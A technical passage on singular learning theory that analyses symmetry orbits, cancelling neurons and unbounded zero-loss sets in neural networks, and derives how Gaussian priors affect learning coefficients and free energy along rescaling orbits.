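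Attention, the part of a transformer that weighs tokens against each other, has a much larger symmetry group. Its scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so replacing W_Q with W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K with W_K gᵀ leaves them unchanged for any invertible matrix g. For keys of dimension d_k, the orbits have up to d_k² dimensions. Some of these symmetries can send the matrices to infinity without rescaling anything. If both matrices start as the 2 × 2 identity and g is the shear with rows (1, s) and (0, 1), then W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K gᵀ each have an off-diagonal entry of size |s|. As |s| increases, both matrices grow without bound, but their product W_Q W_Kᵀ stays the identity. Rotations also belong to the group, but they don't change the size of the matrices.

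Batch normalization shifts and rescales a neuron's input to have mean zero and variance one over a batch of data. Multiplying the weights that produce this input by c > 0 therefore has no effect, and no other weight has to compensate. The orbit is a ray from the origin, and the low-loss region around it is a wedge that widens with distance. Implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the symmetry only approximate. If x has mean zero and variance one, the normalized unit computes wx/√(w² + ε), which approaches x only as w → ∞, whereas every w > 0 would give exactly x if ε were zero.

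The symmetry group of a tanh network is finite. With one hidden layer of h neurons, it has 2^h · h! elements, which come from flipping the signs of neurons and permuting them. Finite orbits are bounded, so if the minimum set of a tanh network is unbounded, these symmetries are not the cause.

### Idle and cancelling neurons

Zhao and colleagues call a symmetry group complete if it connects every two parameters that compute the same function. Sign flips and permutations fail this test as soon as the truth is simpler than the network. Take the three-parameter model

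f(x) = a_1 tanh(x) + a_2 tanh(bx)

with the zero function as the truth. Functions tanh(bx) with different positive values of b are linearly independent, so W_0 consists of exactly four lines:

- a_1 = a_2 = 0, with b free
- a_1 = 0 and b = 0, with a_2 free
- b = 1 and a_2 = −a_1, with a_1 free
- b = −1 and a_2 = a_1, with a_1 free

On the first line, the second neuron has zero outgoing weight, so its incoming weight can take any value. On the third line, the two neurons are identical and their outgoing weights, a and −a, cancel for every a. The only symmetry here flips the signs of a_2 and b, so each orbit has at most two points. Unlike a hyperbola, W_0 crosses itself where the first line meets the others.

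*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) describes all such sets for tanh networks with one hidden layer. A parameter is reducible if some neuron has a zero outgoing weight or zero incoming weights, or if two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that this happens exactly when a smaller network computes the same function. An irreducible parameter is equivalent only to its sign flips and permutations. The equivalents of a reducible parameter form a union of simple families. In each family, the neurons fall into groups that share the same incoming weights up to sign, and a group affects the function only through the signed sum of its outgoing weights, which is zero if the group cancels.

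For these networks, W_0 is finite if the truth needs every hidden neuron and unbounded if it needs fewer. Farrugia-Roberts also proves that in the reducible case, a path of straight segments connects any two equivalent parameters, and the function stays the same along it. If at least half the neurons are spare, seven segments are enough. Earlier work on equivalent parameters left out reducible parameters because they have measure zero in the whole parameter space. Singular learning theory has to include them, because they make up all of W_0 when the truth needs fewer neurons than the network has.

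A neuron needed to represent the truth can also produce an unbounded line. If its outgoing weight is a, a spare neuron can copy its incoming weights, and the two outgoing weights can be γa and (1 − γ)a for any real γ without changing the network's function. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, call this a saddle line, because it usually consists of saddle points of the larger network's loss when the smaller network was at a local minimum. In their experiments with small networks without biases, gradient training ended on a stable stretch of such a line in 10% to 30% of runs. Adding biases removed nearly all of these stable stretches. When the smaller network computes the truth, K is zero along the whole line, so none of its points are saddles.

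ReLU networks have further redundancies. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the neuron max(0, ux + b) always outputs zero when b ≤ 0 and u + b ≤ 0. These conditions define a wedge with positive area in the (u, b) plane, whereas a tanh neuron contributes nothing only if some weight is exactly zero. Pairs of ReLU neurons can also produce linear functions, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, and other pairs can cancel these functions.

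For polynomial networks, it is fairly well understood when the set of parameters computing a function is larger than a single symmetry orbit. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) considers fully connected networks with activation x^r. For large enough r, the function determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling, unless some neuron is inactive (zero incoming or outgoing weights) or redundant (incoming weights proportional to another neuron's). If a layer has such a neuron, the set of parameters computing the function gains at least min(p, q) − 1 dimensions, where p and q are the widths of the neighbouring layers.

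### Dividing out the symmetries

If orbits were the only problem, one could replace R^d by its quotient, in which each orbit is a single point. For the hyperbolas uv = k with k > 0 and u > 0, one could instead keep only the balanced point u = v = √k from each orbit. For k = 1, the set W_0 then shrinks to a point.

Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, carries out this construction for networks with activations x^r, complex weights and no biases. The symmetry group rescales each hidden neuron by a non-zero factor and permutes the neurons within each layer. Distinct orbits can come arbitrarily close to each other. Under (u, v) → (cu, v/c), the origin is an orbit, and so is each axis without the origin, but both axes come arbitrarily close to the origin. Graziani's quotient merges orbits whose closures meet, so these three orbits become one point, and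 the quotient is a line with coordinate uv. An orbit is closed, and so avoids this problem, if no hidden neuron has all its incoming or all its outgoing weights equal to zero.

Cancelling neurons remain in the quotient. Graziani proves that in every fully connected network of this type with at least two neurons in its last hidden layer, infinitely many points of the quotient compute the zero function. The construction gives two neurons in that layer the same incoming weights, all non-zero, and outgoing weight vectors c and −c, so the output is zero. The symmetries cannot shrink this parameter to the origin, because shrinking the incoming weights makes the outgoing ones grow. Multiplying c by different factors then gives infinitely many orbits.

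With one input, two neurons and the activation x², this is easy to see directly. The network computes

a_1(b_1 x)² + a_2(b_2 x)² = (p + q)x², where p = a_1 b_1² and q = a_2 b_2².

Rescaling changes neither p nor q, and the network computes zero whenever q = −p, so each p > 0 gives a different orbit in W_0. The smallest squared norm on that orbit is 6(p/2)^(2/3), which tends to infinity with p. W_0 therefore remains unbounded even if we keep only the smallest parameter from each orbit. The argument works for real weights too.

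In linear convolutional networks, by contrast, all parameters computing the zero function merge into a single point of the quotient. Each layer slides one short filter along its input, and composing the layers amounts to multiplying polynomials whose coefficients are the filter weights. A product of polynomials is zero only if one factor is zero. A rescaling can then shrink all the other filters towards zero, because the filter that would have to grow is zero and stays zero. Two features cannot cancel because each layer has only one filter.

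A function can come from several orbits of parameters without coming from infinitely many. Graziani's main example has two inputs, two outputs, two hidden layers of width two and the activation x². The pair of functions (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)² comes from exactly three orbits of complex parameters, and every neuron in them is active and non-redundant. Inspecting any one of these parameters doesn't reveal the other two orbits, but the three orbits are only three points in the quotient, so they add nothing unbounded to it.

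### Truths at infinity

Resolution maps are proper, but the map from the quotient to functions need not be. When it isn't, parameters can go to infinity in the quotient while the functions they compute stay in a compact set. Cancelling neurons are the simplest example, because a single function has an unbounded preimage. Properness can also fail near a function that no parameter computes.

The image of the map (a, b) → (a, ab) is not closed. It contains every point (s, t) with s ≠ 0, each from the single parameter (s, t/s). On the vertical axis it contains only the origin, whose preimage is the whole line a = 0. The point (0, 1) is therefore missing, but the parameter (δ, 1/δ) maps to (δ, 1), which approaches (0, 1) as δ → 0. If the observations have mean (a, ab) and standard Gaussian noise, and the true mean is (0, 1), then K = (a² + (ab − 1)²)/2. This is half the earlier function, so K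 gets arbitrarily close to zero but W_0 is empty. For every ε > 0, the region K < ε is non-empty and unbounded. The model has no continuous symmetry that could cause this, and changing coordinates on the parameters cannot add the missing point to the image.

In Graziani's setting, if multiplying all weights by a common factor stays within the architecture, the map from the quotient to functions is proper exactly when the origin is the only point of the quotient that computes the zero function. Multiplying the weights by s multiplies the output by a fixed power of s. If parameters ran to infinity in the quotient while their functions stayed bounded, scaling them back to size one would send the functions to zero, and in the limit some point other than the origin would compute the zero function. Conversely, if a point other than the origin computes zero, so does the whole ray through it, which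 is unbounded, so the map is not proper. The map is proper for linear convolutional networks and never for fully connected ones with two or more neurons in the last hidden layer.

Nearly cancelling neurons produce many of the missing functions. Consider two neurons with activation x³ and inputs x and y. For every δ ≠ 0 they can compute

( (x + δy)³ − (x − δy)³ ) / (2δ) = 3x²y + δ²y³.

As δ tends to zero, this approaches 3x²y, which is not a combination of two cubes, and the outgoing weights ±1/(2δ) diverge. Rescaling can reduce the norm of the parameter, but the norm still grows like δ^(−1/4). Adding a third neuron to subtract δ²y³ makes the sum equal 3x²y exactly for every δ ≠ 0. With three neurons, W_0 is therefore non-empty for the same truth, and it contains parameters that go to infinity as δ shrinks.

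Martinelli and colleagues find that ordinary training heads towards such limits. In what they call channels to infinity, the outgoing weights of two neurons diverge with opposite signs while their incoming weights w merge. The difference between the neurons turns into a derivative, and in the limit the pair computes

c σ(⟨w, x⟩) + ⟨v, x⟩ σ′(⟨w, x⟩),

where σ is the activation function. From standard random initializations, networks of several sizes and depths reached these channels with substantial probability on every regression task tried, more often when the target function was rough. The losses there were similar to those at minima with finite weights. These runs minimized the squared error on a fixed dataset without weight decay, so they do not show how much posterior probability a Gaussian prior would leave in a channel. They do show that the limits are not a curiosity of specially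 chosen examples.

The general statement is that the functions computed by a network of fixed size do not form a closed set. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove this in mean square, and in related norms, for all activation functions in common use. The last hidden layer needs two neurons, or just one if the activation is bounded, and the inputs must not be confined to a countable set. Their proof approximates a step function, which no network with a continuous activation can compute. With two ReLU neurons one can take

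s max(0, x) − s max(0, x − 1/s),

which rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1/s. If the truth is the step and x is uniform between −1 and 1, then K = 1/(12s). Balancing the incoming and outgoing weights gives a parameter with squared norm about 4s.

The result depends on how one measures distance. If functions count as close only when they differ little at every input, the functions computed by ReLU networks with one hidden layer form a closed set. Petersen and colleagues conjecture the same for deeper ReLU networks, but for the other common activations the set is still not closed. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) extends the nonclosedness results to norms that also compare derivatives. For regression with Gaussian noise, however, K is half the mean squared difference, so closedness under the stricter measure of distance does not help.

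The weights must diverge to approach such a truth. Petersen and colleagues show that networks with weights below a fixed bound compute a compact set of functions, so no bounded sequence of parameters can approach a function that the network can reach only as a limit. When networks are fitted to data from such a function, the weights of those that nearly minimize the squared error tend to infinity in probability as the sample grows. A Gaussian prior has low density at large weights, so the effect on the free energy depends on how quickly K falls as the norm R of the parameter grows. Along the sequences above, K falls like R^(−2) for the step and like R^(−4) for a·tanh(bx) approaching x. For the two cubes, it falls like R^(−16) if the inputs are independent standard normal variables.

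A true function with ordinary parameters can still have nearby functions that require arbitrarily large weights. Petersen and colleagues prove this for the zero function and networks with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer. Three ReLU neurons can compute a tent of height δ with sides of slope 1/δ and −1/δ. As δ tends to zero, the tent's height vanishes but its slopes grow without bound. Bounded weights can only produce bounded slopes, so any parameters that compute the tents must diverge. The three neurons contribute slopes of 1/δ, −2/δ and 1/δ, and they switch on at points only δ² apart. Moving these points together makes the neurons cancel exactly. With balanced weights, the tents' parameters therefore lie very close to points of W_0 that are far from the origin.

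## What a Gaussian prior does along a rescaling orbit

Rescaling orbits are the mildest of these degeneracies, and in the smallest example one can do every integral exactly. Take the regression

y = abx + noise,

with E[x²] = 1, Gaussian noise of variance one, and independent normal priors of mean zero and variance σ² on a and b. Let z = ab, and let z_0 be the true value of this product. Then

K(a, b) = (ab − z_0)²/2.

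Replacing (a, b) by (ca, b/c) leaves the product ab unchanged, and here c can also be negative. If z_0 is not zero, W_0 is a hyperbola with two branches. If z_0 = 0, it consists of the two coordinate axes.

### The prior on the product

The loss depends on a and b only through z, so V(t) depends only on how the prior distributes z. This distribution is the prior induced on the quotient, where z is the coordinate. If a and b are independent with densities f and g, the density of their product is

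p(z) = ∫ f(a) g(z/a) da/|a|,

a standard rule that *A Heavy-Tailed Algebra for Probabilistic Programming* (2023) also uses. The factor 1/|a| appears because, at fixed a, moving the product by dz means moving b by dz/a. For the Gaussian prior this becomes

p(z) = (1/(πσ²)) ∫_0^∞ exp( −(a² + z²/a²)/(2σ²) ) da/a.

Now substitute a² = |z|e^s. The sum a² + z²/a² becomes 2|z| cosh s, da/a becomes ds/2, and s runs over the whole real line. The integrand is symmetric in s, so

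p(z) = (1/(πσ²)) ∫_0^∞ exp( −|z| cosh s / σ² ) ds = K_0(|z|/σ²) / (πσ²).

The last integral defines K_0, the modified Bessel function of the second kind of order zero. Neither K_0 nor the K_ν used below is related to the loss K or its sample version K_n. Gaunt (2021), in *The basic distributional theory for the product of zero mean correlated normal*, gives the same density and traces work on this distribution back to 1936.

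For small z the density is close to −log|z|/(πσ²), so the prior on the function has an infinite but integrable peak at zero, unlike the Gaussian priors on the two weights. For large z the density falls like exp(−|z|/σ²)/√|z|, more slowly than a Gaussian.

### The learning coefficient

Since K < t means |z − z_0| < √(2t), the sublevel volume is the integral of p over a short interval around z_0. If z_0 ≠ 0, the density is smooth and positive there, and

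V(t) ≈ 2√(2t) · K_0(|z_0|/σ²)/(πσ²).

So λ = 1/2 and m = 1. If z_0 = 0, the interval contains the peak, and integrating the logarithm gives

V(t) ≈ (√(2t)/(πσ²)) · ( log(1/t) + constant ).

So λ = 1/2 again, but m = 2. These are the values for the same loss on a compact square around the origin.

The random part of the free energy causes no trouble either. Write Q for the sum of the squared inputs and ẑ for the least-squares estimate of z. Completing the square gives

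∫ exp(−nK_n) φ da db = exp( Q(ẑ − z_0)²/2 ) · ∫ exp( −Q(z − ẑ)²/2 ) p(z) dz.

The integral over the plane is now an integral over a line. Given the inputs, Q(ẑ − z_0)² is the square of a standard normal variable, so the first factor is bounded in probability. Because Q grows like n, the second factor is close to √(2π/n) p(z_0) when z_0 ≠ 0 and of order (log n)/√n when z_0 = 0. In both cases the free energy formula holds on all of R², and the proof does not restrict a or b to a bounded set.

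With K in place of K_n and σ = 1, z_0 = 1 and n = 1,000, we get p(1) = K_0(1)/π ≈ 0.134, and the integral is about 0.0106. Its negative logarithm is 4.54, of which ½ log n contributes 3.45 and the constant 1.09.

With a uniform prior on the square [−R, R]², the density of the product is log(R²/|z|)/(2R²) for |z| < R². It is also smooth away from zero, with a logarithmic peak there, so λ and m are the same as for the Gaussian and only the constant differs. The table gives minus the logarithm of the integral for several priors at n = 1,000. Its last row uses standard Cauchy priors, whose tails are so heavy that a and b have no mean.

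| Prior on a and b | Density of ab at 1 | Free energy minus nS_n, z_0 = 1 | Free energy minus nS_n, z_0 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.134 | 4.54 | 2.24 |
| Uniform, R = 2 | 0.173 | 4.29 | 2.91 |
| Uniform, R = 10 | 0.0230 | 6.31 | 5.67 |
| Uniform, R = 100 | 0.00046 | 10.22 | 9.85 |
| Cauchy | 0.101 | 4.82 | 2.72 |

Widening the square from R = 10 to R = 100 raises the free energy by about 4, which is more than ½ log n. A wide prior also makes the multiplicity harder to see. When z_0 = 0, the integral is proportional to log R² + ½ log n plus a constant, so the ½ log n term dominates only once n is well above R⁴, which for R = 100 means far more than a hundred million observations. The same happens with a Gaussian prior, where n has to be compared with 1/σ⁴ and σ⁴. The small ReLU experiment of Murfet and colleagues uses σ = 50, for which σ⁴ is about six million.

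### Heavy tails do not change λ here

In the earlier example with mean w/(1 + w²), a heavy-tailed prior lowered λ from 1/2 to 1/4. Nothing similar happens in the product model with independent priors. Suppose that g is continuous and positive and that |b|g(b) never exceeds some constant C. Any density that decreases on both sides of zero satisfies this bound, since b g(b) is then at most the probability between 0 and b. It follows that

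g(z/a)/|a| = |z/a| g(z/a) / |z| ≤ C/|z|.

Averaging over a gives p(z) ≤ C/|z| for any distribution of a. By dominated convergence, p is continuous away from zero. It is also positive there, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 for every z_0 ≠ 0. For two Cauchy priors, the density is log(z²)/(π²(z² − 1)), which equals 1/π² at z = 1.

At z_0 = 0, m = 2 whenever f and g are bounded, and continuous and positive at zero. The part of the integral with |a| between |z| and 1 gives p(z) ≈ 2f(0)g(0) log(1/|z|), and the rest stays bounded, so the tails of f and g don't affect the leading term.

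The two models differ because the low-loss region narrows with distance here, while in the earlier example it contains everything beyond a certain distance.

A proper prior can still break the result if it makes a and b dependent in just the wrong way. For z_0 = 1, take a density proportional to

(log a)^(−3/4) · a^(−(ab − 1)²) for a ≥ 2 and 0 ≤ ab ≤ 2,

and zero elsewhere. It is bounded, and inside this region it is smooth and positive. With s = log a, integrating along the curve ab = z gives ∫ s^(−3/4) exp(−s(z − 1)²) ds, which grows like |z − 1|^(−1/2) near z = 1. The probability of |z − 1| < ε is then of order √ε, so V(t) is of order t^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Yet the local learning coefficient is 1/2 at every point of the hyperbola with a ≥ 2. The example works only because the prior forms a ridge that tightens around the true hyperbola, which nobody could arrange without knowing z_0.

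### Flat priors

A flat prior on the whole plane fails, at every sample size. At each a, the strip |ab − z_0| < ε has width 2ε/|a| in the b direction, so its area is

∫ (2ε/|a|) da,

which diverges both as a → 0 and as |a| → ∞. The same happens with actual data. For fixed a, integrating the likelihood over b gives a constant times 1/|a|, and the integral of that over a is infinite. More observations make the constant smaller but cannot make the integral converge. The posterior is improper for every n.

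This happens even if only a has a flat prior and b keeps its Gaussian one, because the integral of 1/|b| against the Gaussian still diverges at b = 0. The problem does not show up in point estimates. *Implicit Regularization in Variational Bayesian Matrix Factorization* (Nakajima and Sugiyama, 2010) shows that the maximum of the posterior density stays well behaved in this limit, with the product tending to its maximum likelihood value. The paper also derives the Jeffreys prior for the scalar model, a standard non-informative prior based on the Fisher information. It is proportional to √(a² + b²), so it puts even more weight far out along the hyperbola than a flat prior does, and its posterior is also improper.

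A prior that respects the rescaling symmetry could replace the Gaussian. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* identifies 1/|ab|, up to a constant, as such a prior and notes that it is improper. Every invariant prior is improper. In the coordinates z and s = log|a/b|, rescaling shifts s, so an invariant prior must be constant in s and has infinite mass on every set of orbits of positive measure. The likelihood does not depend on s, so the posterior is improper too.

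A similar problem arises in Lee's *A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks*, which begins with a flat prior on all the weights of a network with logistic units. If a neuron's weight and bias go to infinity with their ratio tending to a constant, the neuron tends to a step function and the likelihood to a non-zero constant. This happens over a region of infinite area. Lee therefore keeps all weights below a large bound, such as 100,000, and keeps the matrix of hidden-unit outputs away from linear dependence. When the network is larger than necessary, the second condition removes the part of W_0 in which a neuron has constant output or two neurons duplicate each other. The rest of W_0, in which neurons have zero outgoing weights, is still allowed.

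Lee remarks that the particular bounds generally do not affect the fit. The same is true of the scalar model. On the square [−R, R]², the posterior density of z is proportional to exp(−Q(z − ẑ)²/2) log(R²/|z|), which tends to a normal density as R grows. But the free energy grows roughly as 2 log R, and at R = 100,000 it is 23.1 for z_0 = 1 and n = 1,000. The choice of bound can therefore decide a comparison between models even when it has little effect on their predictions. Lee avoids this problem by comparing models with BIC, which ignores the prior.

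The peak of p at zero does shrink the estimate of the product slightly. Nakajima and Sugiyama consider one observation V of the product with noise of variance one, and priors of standard deviation 100. For V = 1 and V = 2, they find posterior means of 0.92 and 1.93 for the product. Integrating against the density K_0(|z|/10⁴)/(10⁴π) reproduces both numbers. As σ grows, this shrinkage vanishes only like 1/log σ. It is much larger under the variational approximation, which replaces the posterior with one in which a and b are independent. The estimates are then 0 and 1.5. *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Matrix Factorization* (Nakajima and Sugiyama, 2011) calls shrinkage that persists under flat priors "model-induced regularization".

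### More weights, or more neurons

In a deep linear network with one neuron per layer, the regression coefficient is a product of L weights, z = w_1 w_2 ··· w_L. If z_0 ≠ 0, the density of z is still smooth and positive at z_0, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 for every L.

For z_0 = 0, the peak becomes taller with depth. Near zero, the main contribution comes from weights between −σ and σ, where each Gaussian density is roughly (2πσ²)^(−1/2). After fixing the size of the product, the logarithms of L − 1 of the weights remain free and fill a simplex of volume (log(1/|z|))^(L−1)/(L−1)!, up to lower powers of the logarithm. Counting signs gives

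p(z) ≈ 2^(L−1) (log(1/|z|))^(L−1) / ( (2π)^(L/2) (L−1)! σ^L ).

So V(t) is of order √t (log(1/t))^(L−1), and m = L. *On Stein's method for products of normal random variables and zero bias* (Gaunt, 2013) gives the exact density in terms of a Meijer G-function, a general family that includes K_0, and finds the same power of the logarithm. The constant printed there lacks a factor of 2^(L−1), as comparison with K_0 at L = 2 shows. The factor arises because the G-function's argument contains z², which doubles the logarithm.

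The free energy formula now reads

F_n = nS_n + ½ log n − (L−1) log log n + O_p(1),

but for deep products it becomes accurate only at enormous n. With L = 10 and n = 1,000, the two logarithmic terms add up to −14, although minus the logarithm of ∫ exp(−nK)φ dw can never be negative. The bounded remainder has to make up the difference. In fact a Gaussian prior with σ = 1 already puts roughly four fifths of its mass where |z| < √(2/n), so a thousand observations hardly constrain the weights at all.

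Adding neurons in parallel has the opposite effect. For z = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 with Gaussian priors, Gaunt's formulas for averages of products give the density

p(z) = exp(−|z|/σ²) / (2σ²).

This is the Laplace distribution, whose density is finite at zero, so m drops back to 1 even when the true coefficient is zero, and λ stays at 1/2. In both extensions, the calculation still reduces to the density of one number. General polynomial models can't be reduced this way and require bounds on volumes instead.

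### The orbit integral for a whole neuron

A real neuron has several weights on each side. Let u in R^p contain its incoming weights and bias, and let v in R^q contain its outgoing weights. Rescaling sends (u, v) to (cu, v/c) and multiplies volume by c^(p−q). The Gaussian weight of the orbit, up to a constant, is therefore

∫_0^∞ exp( −(c²|u|² + |v|²/c²)/(2σ²) ) c^(p−q) dc/c.

Set ν = (p − q)/2 and substitute c² = (|v|/|u|) e^s. As before, the exponent becomes −|u||v| cosh s/σ². The factor c^(p−q) becomes (|v|/|u|)^ν e^(νs), and folding the integral at s = 0 gives

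(|v|/|u|)^ν ∫_0^∞ exp( −|u||v| cosh s / σ² ) cosh(νs) ds = (|v|/|u|)^((p−q)/2) K_((p−q)/2)(|u||v|/σ²).

The first factor depends on which point of the orbit one starts from, and it cancels the change in the volume element from one point to another. One can remove it by always starting from the balanced point, where |u| = |v|. Equivalently, the invariant r = |u||v| has prior density proportional to

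r^((p+q)/2 − 1) K_ν(r/σ²),

while the directions of u and v are uniform and independent of r.

The limits of K_ν, which *Asymptotic approximations for the distribution of the product of correlated normal random* (2023) lists, show what this prior does at both ends. For large x, K_ν(x) ≈ √(π/(2x)) e^(−x). The induced prior therefore contains the factor

exp( −|u||v|/σ² ),

an exponential penalty on the product of the norms. The exponent is no accident: on each orbit, the smallest value of (|u|² + |v|²)/(2σ²) is |u||v|/σ², reached at the balanced point. The approximation needs r/σ² to be large compared with both 1 and (p − q)², which can fail for a neuron with many more inputs than outputs. For a fixed prior the penalty does not grow with n, so it shifts estimates by an amount of order 1/n. In the scalar model, Nakajima and Sugiyama's formula for the posterior maximum moves the product towards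 zero by exactly 1/(nσ²) when the inputs are all one.

For small r, the density of r behaves like r^(min(p,q) − 1), with an extra factor log(1/r) if p = q. This determines λ and m for an idle linear neuron. If the output is v⟨u, x⟩, the inputs are standard normal and the truth is zero, then K = r²/2, so λ = min(p, q)/2, with m = 1 if p ≠ q and m = 2 if p = q. When the truth is a non-zero matrix of rank one, the quotient near it is a smooth space of dimension p + q − 1 with a positive density, so λ = (p + q − 1)/2 and the unbounded direction of the orbit contributes nothing to it.

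In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron has its own orbit integral, and the total Gaussian weight is the product of these integrals. Deeper networks are harder to analyze. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) describes orbits by the products of weights along paths, and notes that only a product of two Gaussians has a density of this Bessel type. Different paths also share weights, so their products are dependent.

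Working with single points of an orbit can loosen PAC-Bayes bounds. These bounds limit the generalization error through the Kullback-Leibler divergence of a posterior from a prior, and rescaling the posterior can make this divergence arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that, for an isotropic Gaussian prior, exactly one rescaling minimizes it. In their experiments on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, that rescaling typically cut the divergence to a quarter of its value and halved the bound. Comparing the two distributions after removing the symmetry could lower the divergence further and cannot raise it, but Rouchouse and colleagues know of no practical way to compute that divergence.

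### The spread along the orbit

The likelihood is constant on an orbit, so the posterior conditioned on the orbit is the same as the prior conditioned on it, for every dataset of any size n. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) expresses this redundancy for whole networks by writing the posterior as a continuous mixture over scaling factors and a discrete mixture over permutations.

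In the scalar model the position along the orbit is s = log|a/b|. Given z, its density is

exp( −|z| cosh s / σ² ) / ( 2K_0(|z|/σ²) ).

As n grows, z approaches z_0 and this density approaches a fixed shape. For σ = 1 and z_0 = 1, the standard deviation of s is 0.86, and a² has mean K_1(1)/K_0(1) ≈ 1.43 and standard deviation 1.35. Increasing n from a thousand to a million shrinks the posterior standard deviation of ab from 0.032 to 0.001 but barely changes the spread of a². Half of the mass lies on each branch of the hyperbola.

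As n grows, the maximum of the posterior density approaches the balanced points, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. But the posterior as a whole never concentrates there, because only the prior distinguishes one point of the orbit from another, and its influence stays fixed. A prior whose variance shrinks with n could make the posterior concentrate at these points.

The usual Gaussian approximation, which replaces the posterior near its maximum with a normal distribution, overestimates the posterior's width along the flat direction. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* uses a version of it to argue that the posterior variance along flat directions equals the prior variance. At the balanced point the flat direction is that of (a − b)/√2, and its exact variance on one branch is 0.43 when σ = 1 and z_0 = 1, less than half the prior variance. The exact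 variance is smaller because a² + b² increases faster along the curved hyperbola than along the straight tangent line that the approximation follows. With one such Gaussian on each branch, the approximate free energy at n = 1,000 is 4.11 instead of 4.54, and the gap does not close as n grows.

The Laplace approximation gets worse away from the balanced point. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* studies the common practice of choosing σ to maximize the approximate marginal likelihood. For the network c max(0, ax) with positive inputs and plenty of data, its formula gives a prior variance close to a² + c². The variance is about 2 when a = c = 1, but about 100 when the same function is written with a = 10 and c = 0.1. The paper proposes moving the network to a standard point on its orbit before applying the approximation. The exact marginal likelihood doesn't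 need this step because it integrates over the whole orbit.

For neurons with p ≠ q, the balanced point is not even typical. The conditional density of s = log(|u|/|v|) is proportional to exp(νs − r cosh s/σ²), and from it one obtains

E|u|² − E|v|² = σ²(p − q)

on every orbit, and hence under the posterior for any data. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* proves the corresponding identity between adjacent layers of deep ReLU networks without biases. Consider a neuron with 784 inputs, a bias and 10 outputs, with σ = 1, and suppose the data fix |u||v| at 1. The posterior density is highest where both norms are 1. Yet nearly all the mass on the orbit lies where |u| is about 28 and |v| about 0.036, because there are so many more directions in which u can be large.

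If the true product is instead zero, |ab| in the scalar model is of order 1/√n, and the density of s is nearly flat over a range that widens like log n. Once n is large enough, a and b are both small over most of this range, so the posterior converges to the origin, but very slowly. At typical values of the product, |a| and |b| can both be below 0.1 only once n exceeds about 10,000, and the probability that either exceeds a given threshold falls only like 1/log n.

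## Polynomial models with a Gaussian prior

The product of two weights allowed an exact calculation because its loss depends on a single number, which is not true of most models. But K is still a polynomial in the weights for any network with linear or polynomial activations, provided the inputs have enough finite moments. If K is zero at some real parameter, the free energy formula holds for a Gaussian prior on all of R^d. Here λ is the smallest local learning coefficient on W_0, which is attained at some finite point, and m is the largest multiplicity among the points that attain it.

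The proof deals separately with the sublevel volume V(t) and with the random difference between K_n and K.

### Adding a point at infinity

One obstacle to making R^d compact was that K can be zero along one path to infinity and grow without limit along another, as (uv − 1)² does. Raïs (1973), in *Solutions élémentaires invariantes*, sets out a way round this that Michael Atiyah published in 1970 while studying differential equations. Let D be the degree of K, and define

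ρ(w) = 1/(1 + ‖w‖²), K̃(w) = ρ(w)^D K(w).

Write K as K_0 + … + K_D, where K_j collects the terms of degree j. In the coordinates y = w/‖w‖², which move infinity to the origin,

K̃ = Σ_j K_j(y) ‖y‖^(2(D−j)) / (1 + ‖y‖²)^D, ρ = ‖y‖² / (1 + ‖y‖²).

No negative powers of ‖y‖ appear, so both functions are analytic at y = 0. They are therefore analytic on the d-dimensional sphere formed by adding one point to R^d, and this sphere is compact.

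Now resolve K̃ and ρ together. As Lin notes, a resolution of the product of several functions also resolves each of them. Because the sphere is compact, finitely many charts are enough. In each chart, up to positive factors,

K̃ = ∏ u_j^(2k_j), ρ = ∏ u_j^(2l_j), |g′(u)| = ∏ |u_j|^(h_j).

The volume element on R^d is a constant times ρ^(−d) times the volume element on the sphere, so the zeta function is a constant times the integral of K̃^z ρ^(−Dz−d) φ over the sphere. Since ‖w‖² = 1/ρ − 1, the Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−1/(2σ²ρ)).

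If l_j > 0, the whole surface u_j = 0 lies at infinity. Near this surface the Gaussian is smaller than any power of u_j, so the integral over u_j converges for every z, whatever negative powers of u_j the other factors contribute, and the surface adds no pole.

If l_j = 0, the surface u_j = 0 contains points where every other coordinate is non-zero. ρ is positive there, so these points correspond to finite parameters. If k_j > 0, these parameters lie in W_0, and the zeta function of a small ball around any of them already has the pole at −(h_j+1)/(2k_j). The same argument applies where several such surfaces cross, so the order of the pole also comes from a finite parameter. The leading poles from different charts cannot cancel because every integrand is positive.

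The zeta function has only real poles, so V(t) ≈ C t^λ (−log t)^(m−1) by a standard Tauberian theorem, which recovers the growth of a function from its transform.

Both kinds of surface appear in the hyperbola example, K = (ab − 1)². Substituting a = 1/s and b = s(1 + δ) with s > 0 gives K = δ² and da db = ds dδ/s. The surface δ = 0 contains finite parameters and gives the pole at −1/2. The surface s = 0 lies at infinity, where the factor 1/s makes the integral diverge under a flat prior. A Gaussian prior multiplies this factor by roughly exp(−1/(2σ²s²)) near s = 0, which removes the divergence.

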